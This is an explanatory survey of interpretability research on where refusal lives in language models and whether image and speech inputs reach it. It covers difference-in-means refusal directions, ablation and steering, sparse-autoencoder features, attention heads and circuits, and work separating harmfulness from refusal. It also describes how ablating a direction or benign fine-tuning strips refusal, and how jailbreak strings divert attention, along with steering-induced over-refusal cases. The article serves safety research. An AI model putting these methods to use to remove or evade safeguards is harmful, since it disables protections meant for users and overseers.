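# Where refusal happens inside a language model, and whether images, speech and other added inputs reach it

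## What is refusal, and how do pictures and sound enter a language model?

A language model refuses when it declines to help with a request. For example, a chat assistant asked how to build a weapon replies that it cannot help, usually within the first few words. Developers train chat models to refuse so that the models do not assist with crime or abuse, and most of the training examples are typed text. Many assistants now also accept photographs, screenshots and speech, so a harmful request can arrive in a form that was rare in the model's refusal training.

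Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, have partly located the internal signals behind a model's refusal of typed requests. Whether a picture or a spoken sentence reaches those signals depends on how the model processes a request and where in that process other kinds of input enter.

### From a request to the first word of the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Phi-4-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, according to the company's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. In Phi-4-Mini, each embedding has 3,072 numbers.

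The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. A layer does not replace the numbers it receives. It computes something from them and adds the result. The running total for one token is the token's residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe each layer as two additions. If x is a token's activation on entering the layer, then

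y = x + Attention(x and the activations of all earlier tokens)

z = y + MLP(y)

and z goes on to the next layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and one entry becomes the next token of the text. The model adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process.

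Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template: a marker that opens the user's turn, then the request, then one or more markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The markers after the request are a good place to look for refusal. Attention only runs backwards, so these markers can draw on the whole request, while a word in the middle of it cannot draw on the words that follow. Arditi and colleagues take their measurements at these positions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) uses only the last one, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as help, so D'Incà and colleagues intervene only on the first generated token.

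### What safety training changes

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At that stage it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. This training adjusts the model's existing weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) until a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal likely. The model itself therefore produces the refusal, although a company may also add a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model.

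Multimodal models, which accept more than text, mostly inherit their safety behaviour from the language model inside them. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to harmful images and videos being harder to collect or create than harmful text. Some safety data does include images. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, a survey by An, Lu and colleagues (2026), lists two datasets, SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, that give examples of safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests containing images. Microsoft also included some safety examples in the image-and-text data for Phi-4-Multimodal, the version of its model that accepts pictures and sound.

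### Attaching an encoder to a finished model

Most research on refusal and images concerns adapted models, which developers make by attaching new parts to an existing text model. The simplest design comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, a model with three parts. An encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the picture. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions. A projector, which in LLaVA is a single matrix W, converts each encoder vector Z into a vector H = W·Z of the same length as a word embedding. The language model then receives the converted vectors in the same sequence as the embeddings of the typed words, and its layers treat both alike.

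A typed token must come from the model's vocabulary, but a projector can output any vector, so the converted vectors don't have to match any word. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model and compared its image vectors with all of its word embeddings. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most patches the best match scored only about 0.1, and the nearest "words" were fragments unrelated to the picture, such as "_status".

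Image vectors become more like text vectors as they move through the layers. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added image input to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion parameters, by training a 50-million-parameter projector and leaving everything else unchanged. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 at the model's input, 0.46 twelve layers in, and 0.91 at layer 77, near the end.

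Kim and colleagues credit the language model with gradually translating images into text, but Lee and colleagues disagree about where the content comes from. They used a method that accounts for what the remaining layers will do to an activation, and found that patches showing a dog could already be decoded as "dog" at layer 12. A simple classifier could also tell the object from its background in the projector's raw output. The two groups studied models of very different sizes, so both may be right about the models they studied. But a vector can carry a concept without resembling any word, so a poor match with the vocabulary is weak evidence that a model cannot detect something harmful in an image.

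Speech enters adapted models in much the same way, as a stream of vectors. Phi-4-Multimodal produces one for every 80 milliseconds of sound, or 750 a minute. The more recent speech encoder described in Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces half as many, 375 a minute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes another way to add images. Meta inserted extra attention layers that draw directly on the image encoder's output, so the image never joins the sequence of tokens.

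### Turning images into tokens

The other way to add an input channel is to give pictures their own tokens in the model's vocabulary. Meta's Chameleon is the standard example, and *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on it, gives the figures. A separate network, the image tokenizer, converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each of which is one of 8,192 image codes in a total vocabulary of 65,536. Each code has a learned embedding, just as a word does, and the model learns to predict the next token whether it belongs to a sentence or a picture.

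Other developers have extended the idea. By An and colleagues' count, the model Emu3.5 adds 32,768 codes, and AnyGPT adds 8,192 for images, 1,024 for speech and 8,192 for music. A single model can also use both designs. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that takes in sound as continuous vectors through a projector and also has 6,561 discrete audio codes, which it uses to produce speech.

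### The order of training

The order in which a model learns may affect its safety more than the form of its inputs does. An adapted model usually goes through text training, including safety training, before it learns to handle other inputs. Liu and colleagues started from Vicuna, an existing chat model. They trained the projector alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images. Microsoft finished all of Phi-4-Mini's text training and froze the model before adding encoders, projectors and LoRA modules, which are small sets of extra weights that modify what the frozen layers compute. Meta trained its speech adapter for Llama 3 on a language model that had already been fine-tuned, and left that model unchanged during the adapter's training.

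In all of these cases, the original safety examples consisted of word embeddings, because the encoder's vectors did not yet exist for that model. If the finished system refuses a harmful picture, either refusal has carried over from text or someone later added safety examples with pictures. When developers also train the language model itself, as Liu and colleagues did, they change the same weights that safety training had set. Freezing the model avoids this, but it doesn't train the model to handle the new vectors.

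A natively multimodal model learns from text and other inputs together from an early stage. Chameleon is one such model, and it turns images into codes, but others need not. Lee and colleagues note that developers build most current vision-language models by training the encoder and the language model together, and many of these keep a projector. These models have already learned from pictures when safety training starts, so the safety examples can include pictures, though only tests can show whether this makes refusal more consistent across channels.

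### Reading and changing an activation

An activation of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow through that space. Two dimensions are enough to show how researchers use them. In this example, the activation is (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1.

Projection measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. If refused requests differ from answered ones along the arrow's direction, the 3 indicates how far the current request lies towards refusal.

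Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding it twice gives (6.2, 1.6), and the reading rises from 3 to 5. Ablation removes the direction. The activation contains 3 units of it, so ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves (3.2, -2.4). The new reading is 3.2 × 0.6 - 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Both numbers change, but the part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same. Arditi and colleagues repeat the subtraction for every token and after every addition in every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back.

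A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations without changing them. In the example, it could be the rule "harmful if the reading exceeds 2". In practice, a computer fits the direction and the cut-off to activations that people have already labelled. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because a classifier can pick up a pattern that has no effect on the answer. Ablation and steering are stronger tests because the researcher changes one thing in the activation and checks whether the answer changes too. Arditi and colleagues used these tests to tie refusal to a single direction in 13 open chat models.

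### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually count refusals by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute and works well on formulaic refusals, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense or contains anything harmful. They therefore also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The two scores can differ. For example, if a model misreads a picture and writes about something else, its answer doesn't count as a refusal but is still harmless.

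A refusal rate on harmful requests also means little by itself, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Researchers have to measure over-refusal as well, which is the refusal of harmless requests. D'Incà and colleagues define the ideal as refusing every unsafe request and no safe ones. But when they steered the model Gemma 3 at its tenth layer, it refused 96.4% of the safe requests, which asked only for captions of harmless images. An intervention like that lowers the model's refusal threshold, meaning how strong the case for refusing must be before the model refuses, without making the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

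### How a new channel can fail

If a model refuses a typed request but helps when the same request arrives as a picture or a recording, it may not have recognised the harm in the second version. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) argues this for images. The model's attention to the word "bomb" in a typed request was strong enough to produce a refusal, but when the dangerous object was in a picture, its attention to that part of the image was too weak.

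Another possibility is that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse as a result. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared typed requests with versions that combined text and image, and found that refusal of the unsafe ones fell by 31.61% on average across four open models. The boundary between refusing and answering that the models had learned from text still worked, since pushing an activation across it produced a refusal even for harmless inputs. But most harmful requests with images fell on the answering side. The paper also reports that between 83% and 98% of the answers the models gave engaged at least partly with the unsafe intent, which rules out a failure to read the request. This does not quite show that the models recognised the harm, because a model can understand what someone wants and still miss that it is dangerous.

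The third explanation is that later training has damaged refusal itself. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three speech models on harmless recordings. In the worst case, which was Kimi-Audio trained on samples chosen for their closeness in meaning to harmful requests, the share of harmful spoken requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. With the same number of samples picked at random, it was 5.38%. The audio encoders were frozen, so the change had to be in the language model. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected the harm but no longer acted on it. From the outside, this looks the same as a working refusal mechanism that the input fails to reach, and telling the two apart requires comparing the model before and after the extra training.

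## Where does refusal live in a model that reads only text?

In the most closely studied text models, refusal depends on a signal that becomes readable in the middle layers, at the template markers between the request and the answer. Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction in each model. Later studies have found further directions and traced some of the components that write the signal and respond to it.

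### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. For every layer l and every template position i after the request, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

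r(i, l) = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This method is called difference-in-means. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to a single request, such as its subject or length, and keeps what separates the two sets. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) for harmful requests and (2, -1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), whose length is 5. Dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8), the arrow from the earlier example. The length is the distance between the two averages. Adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one.

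The calculation produces one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position, so a model with 32 layers and five markers after the request has 160. The team tested every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most. They rejected candidates that could not produce refusal when added or whose removal noticeably changed responses to harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there may represent little more than the word "I", as in "I cannot", and removing it would only stop the model from writing that word.

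The team added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal, because generating a full answer for every candidate would have taken too much computation. They then converted the total, P, into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A score of 0 means a 50% probability of refusal, and a score of 5 means about 99.3%.

In nine of the 13 models, the best direction came from the last marker before the answer. The depth varied widely between models: layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

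The team then ran two tests on new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the team ablated the direction, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. The team also added the direction at a single layer while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B normally answered a request for three physical benefits of yoga with a list that began with flexibility and strength. With the direction added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

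Ablation did little damage to the models' other abilities, so a general breakdown cannot explain the loss of refusal. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before ablation. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower on it, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model might otherwise refuse to discuss. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent, which weakens refusal as a safeguard in openly released models.

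### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves open

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They mean that removing it largely stops models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes models refuse requests they would otherwise answer. These experimental results have exceptions, so "necessary" and "sufficient" are weaker claims here than in logic.

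Llama-2 7B is one exception. With the direction removed from the model, a classifier judged 79.9% of its answers to 159 harmful requests to be harmful. The figure was 22.6% when the model also received its default system prompt, standing instructions that tell it to avoid harmful content. Some written instructions can apparently still prevent harmful answers when the direction is gone. The same instructions made almost no difference to Qwen 7B, so this effect may be particular to Llama 2.

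Passing the test for necessity also does not show that a direction is the only one that matters. Refusal could depend on several signals at once, and an experiment that removes one of them would not reveal the others. In the test for sufficiency, adding a vector can create activations that no real request would produce, so the model may refuse by a route it does not normally use.

The name "refusal direction" is also slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two averages differed in harmfulness as much as in refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Gemma's warning about yoga would fit a direction that represents danger.

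### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by averaging. They started with a random direction and adjusted it in small steps, favouring directions that caused refusal when added and stopped it when removed, and penalising changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions controlled refusal about as well as difference-in-means directions or better. They also had milder side effects, with a drop in TruthfulQA score that was about 40% smaller on average.

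The team then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every positive combination of several directions at right angles to one another. With two directions, it is a wedge containing every direction between them. The team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried. The weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added, though the decline was smaller in larger models. The team suggests that wider activations leave more room for separate directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model they tested and 1,536 in the smallest.

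A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding the first raises the reading along (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, and adding the second raises it by 0.8. If the model's later layers responded only to that reading, both arrows would produce refusal through the same mechanism.

Removing one direction from a model's activations can affect another direction even when the two are at right angles. The activation's component along the other direction is unchanged at first, but the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both across layers on 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

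They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one does not change the cosine similarity between the other and the activations at any layer examined. The search still found several refusal directions that approximately met this standard. Each had a weaker effect than the one before, but a clearly stronger effect than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more reduced it more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. This suggests that they are not all versions of one signal, because the later removals would then have added little.

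This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, at least in Gemma 2 2B, but weaker evidence about how many the model uses in practice. An optimiser searching for any effective direction can find one that ordinary requests never activate. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing text that suppressed one of the independent directions, which shows that typed input can affect it. But they trained every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

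Some newer models seem to need more than one direction removed. Ablating a single direction was not enough to stop refusal in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but ablating several reduced it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals work the same way as refusals of harmful requests in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They sorted prompts from four benchmarks into 11 categories. Six concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The other five covered requests that treat the model as human, requests beyond its abilities, two kinds of incomplete or ambiguous request, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

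For each category, the team computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 that did not. The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, a typical pair had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled directions for unclear or impossible requests.

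The steering results were simpler, because all 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The team assembled 200 prompts on which the unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. When they added any one direction to Gemma at high strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. A direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals about not being human, while safety directions produced refusals about harm and the law. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single knob that turns up refusal for every kind of request at once.

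At these strengths the models refused almost everything, which would hide many differences between directions. When the team steered more weakly, the directions for unclear and impossible requests raised refusal somewhat more slowly, but with the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The direction for incomplete requests had little effect on Qwen, which refused 50% of the prompts it should refuse and 47% of the harmless ones, about the same as without steering.

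Removing directions produced much larger differences. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing. The "mixed" direction came from prompts in all 11 categories.

| Model | Directions from one category (lowest to highest) | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

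One explanation is that a model has several routes to refusal. Adding a direction would then cause refusal by activating any one of them, but preventing refusal would require blocking them all.

The figures for single categories may overstate the point. Arditi and colleagues had largely removed refusal of harmful requests from Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B with one direction each, but they used four times as many prompts as Joad and colleagues and tested every candidate direction before choosing one. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals on two of their benchmarks, while refusal of unclear and impossible requests stayed at roughly 30% to 50%. Given that result, the 1.8% to 14.1% that their general safety direction achieved on the pooled prompts seems surprisingly low. The success of the mixed direction is easier to interpret, because it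 shows that the categories have much in common.

Part of the difference between directions may also come from the prompts. A direction computed from questions about crime will reflect crime as well as refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of an invented person, and another asks for something it should not give, such as private details of a real one. The other two are nearly identical prompts that the model can answer.

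Son and colleagues tested three models and a further-trained version of each. The directions for "cannot know" and "should not say" were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the model, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. The reasons for refusing separated sharply only in the last layers, where one was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy" and the other with words such as "presently". Son and colleagues describe this as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to a refusal and later layers supply the grounds.

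However, the probes transferred much better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the "cannot know" cases correctly, but a probe trained on "cannot know" refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. If both kinds of refusal relied on a single shared commitment, the probes should transfer about equally well in both directions. The prompts were also unusually clear-cut, because the team kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

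### Breaking a direction into features

To find out why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues broke them into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few components from a long list:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + b

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each f is the strength of that direction in the current activation, and b is a constant. A feature is a direction together with its strength. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately while keeping most strengths at zero. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, the autoencoder describes an activation of 2,048 numbers with 50 features from a list of 32,768.

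Difference-in-means starts with prompts that a researcher has labelled harmful or harmless. An autoencoder usually learns from unlabelled general text, so it is less likely to reproduce the researcher's categories. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest, often with another language model writing the summary. To test the feature's effect, they change its strength and put the rebuilt activation back into the model. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) does this for refusal by setting chosen features to zero.

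The method's sum never matches the activation exactly, so it may leave out something that matters. Summaries can also mislead. Joad and colleagues found features that seemed to concern harm when they used prompts from one benchmark, and the limits of the model's abilities when they used another.

For each of their 11 categories, Joad and colleagues picked ten features that were active more often on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. A small set of features recurred across the categories, but many others appeared in only one or a few and matched particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Adding the average of a category's ten feature directions raised correct and mistaken refusals together, much as steering with the full directions had. Random features had a weaker, less regular effect. Directions rebuilt from the selected features had cosine similarities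 of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

Two directions can share a component and still look different. If each consists of equal parts of the shared component and a component of its own, with all three components at right angles to one another, their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Steering with either direction adds the shared component, which could produce the refusal, while the direction's own component affects its wording.

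In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identified the features behind refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in every category. Suppressing these shared features reduced refusal more than suppressing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category.

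The category-specific features seemed to represent the harmful subject matter, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing them lowered the activity of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Features for harm therefore appear to help activate the features for refusal, which is one reason to treat harmfulness as a separate signal. The refusal features were most active at the template markers after the request, where Arditi and colleagues had found their directions. This agreement is limited evidence because Yeo and colleagues considered only features whose directions lay close to a difference-in-means direction, so they could not have found a refusal feature unrelated to it.

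A refusal direction can also contain a feature that mainly chooses the opening word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared refusals with wrong answers in a small model and broke the resulting direction into features. Only one feature produced the opening token "As", a common start to a refusal, and the direction's causal effect came through that token. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last layers to avoid this kind of result. A direction that works by setting the first word can change the refusal rate considerably without showing much about how the model distinguishes the requests it refuses.

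### Attention heads and circuits

Other research examines which parts of the model put these features into an activation. The content of a request can reach the markers at the end only through attention, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a head as a QK circuit, which determines how much weight a token gives to each earlier token, and an OV circuit, which determines what information the head copies from them. According to the paper, the refusal direction typically emerges in the middle layers and rarely in early ones.

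Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head in Qwen 1.8B contributed to the refusal direction at the last marker, and examined the eight that contributed most. On harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request itself. When the team appended a string known to defeat refusal, the heads shifted their attention to the string, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This suggests that these heads normally carry information from the harmful words to the end of the prompt, although the team tested only one model and one string.

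No single head seems to be essential to refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), switching off the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time had no effect on its refusal rate. Groups of heads can matter, however. In a model that can reason in writing before it answers, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified a set of heads whose removal reduced refusal more than removing random heads did. The most influential heads in the set were in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models reduce refusal.

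These results are compatible if several heads carry similar information, so that the others make up for the loss of any one. Models may also differ in how refusal is distributed among their components. Joad and colleagues mention related work on refusal features that stay inactive until a researcher suppresses earlier ones, which would be another form of backup.

Circuit studies consider many components together. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can draw the model as a network, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output. A circuit is a subset of edges that reproduces a behaviour by itself. To test a circuit, researchers run the model with normal values on the circuit's edges and replace the values on all other edges with those from a run in which the behaviour doesn't occur.

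Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used this method to follow a refusal direction after adding it to a model or subtracting it. They counted a circuit as adequate if it recovered 85% of the steering effect. A circuit that met this threshold needed about 10% of the later edges in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B. The remaining edges recovered almost none of the effect by themselves.

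The team also trained steering directions on examples, using two different methods. The three kinds of direction were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one kind also worked for the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Directions that look different can feed the same later components, which offers another explanation for the single control knob.

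Cheng and colleagues also fixed every head's attention pattern at the values it had without steering. Performance dropped by only 8.83%, so the added direction works mainly by changing what information the heads copy rather than where they attend. Where the heads attend does seem to matter for ordinary refusals, since the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B had to attend to the request. Steering can skip that step because it supplies the signal directly, so experiments that add a refusal direction are weak evidence about how a request produces one.

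The components involved also overlap across kinds of harm. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) selected a circuit for each of five harm categories in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing 20% of 126,976 channels (the individual numbers that the MLPs output). On average, two circuits shared 57% of the channels found in either, compared with about 11% for two random selections of that size. Most of the selected channels were in early and late layers, whereas other studies find the refusal direction in the middle layers. These findings may be compatible if early components help to write the signal, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and late components turn it into words, but none of these studies has tested this.

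### Depending on a signal and computing it

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for the earlier edges in Qwen2.5-7B that produce the reading along a difference-in-means direction at layer 15. They removed the direction throughout the model, then gave selected edges their normal values back and checked whether the reading returned. A connected set of 699 of the 260,956 edges restored 98.8% of it.

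They also tested a larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges from the same search. Ablating these reduced the refusal rate on 64 harmful requests from 93.8% to 20.3%. The average log-odds of opening with a refusal fell from 4.9 to -9.7, or from a probability of about 99% to less than 0.01%. Ablating random sets of the same size barely changed the log-odds. They then left the 3,000 edges ablated and restored a single number for each token, its value along the refusal direction at layer 15. This raised the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

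This is the strongest support so far for the original single-direction account, at least for one model, because almost everything that those 3,000 edges contributed to the start of a refusal passed through one direction. The result does not rule out the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, because the search began from this direction and selected edges that feed it. The score also covers only the start of an answer.

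The same study shows that steering along a direction can strongly change a behavior even when that direction doesn't account for most of the behavior's natural variation. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran similar experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering along a sycophancy direction cut the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then compared runs in which written instructions made the model sycophantic with runs in which they did not. Swapping the activations' values along this direction between those runs removed only 29.7% of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. The rest of the difference lay elsewhere in the activations.

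They did not run the equivalent test for refusal, which would change the request from harmful to harmless and swap only the reading. Their refusal experiments began by deleting the direction, so the 699 edges are those that can rebuild a deleted signal. Many more edges may be involved when a harmful request first creates that signal.

We can therefore say that refusal "lives" somewhere in the model if changing a signal there changes the model's answer. For typed requests, the best-supported place is a small group of directions in the middle layers, read at the markers after the request. The model may still work out whether to refuse somewhere else. Similarly, cutting a doorbell's wire silences the bell, even though the wire only carries the signal from the button.

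## Is recognising harm the same as deciding to refuse?

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found might represent either harm or refusal. Harm and refusal occur together except when a model mistakenly helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of mistake in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and concluded that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

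### Before and after the template markers

Zhao and colleagues observed that models refused harmful requests much less often when they left out the chat-template markers that follow a request. The markers cannot be adding new information about the request, because its last token can already draw on all of it. To find out what changes after the request ends, they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

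At each position they formed two reference groups, harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes, harmful requests it had answered and harmless requests it had refused, resembled more. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last marker they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer.

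Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their interpretation. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless. In that case, activations at the last marker could still represent the model's classification of harmfulness, even when it is wrong. Comparing groups cannot rule this out, so the team changed the activations and observed the effect on the answers.

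### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

They computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so they could not tell the directions apart by counting refusals.

The team therefore reversed what each reply meant. In the prompt, they said that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it as "No". When they asked about making a bomb instead, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

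This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The same direction makes a model decline an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" here, so it cannot simply be making certain opening words more likely.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement, but the evidence for this is weaker. "No" is the right answer about the cake, but the refusal direction might favour that word regardless of the question. Adding the direction to the question about the bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which, taken literally, would mean that the model now considered a bomb harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain instead that the direction triggers words with the meaning of refusal. That is plausible, but if so, the "No" about the cake reveals little about the model's judgement.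 Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would test that judgement better.

### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and Latent Guard

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that the jailbreaks they tested lowered the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal high. In those cases, the models apparently represented the requests as harmful but still answered. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Roh and colleagues reached the same conclusion about speech models that no longer refused.

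Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. This could explain why training a model to accept one kind of harmful request sometimes weakens its refusal of others, because the training may alter a refusal signal that all the categories share.

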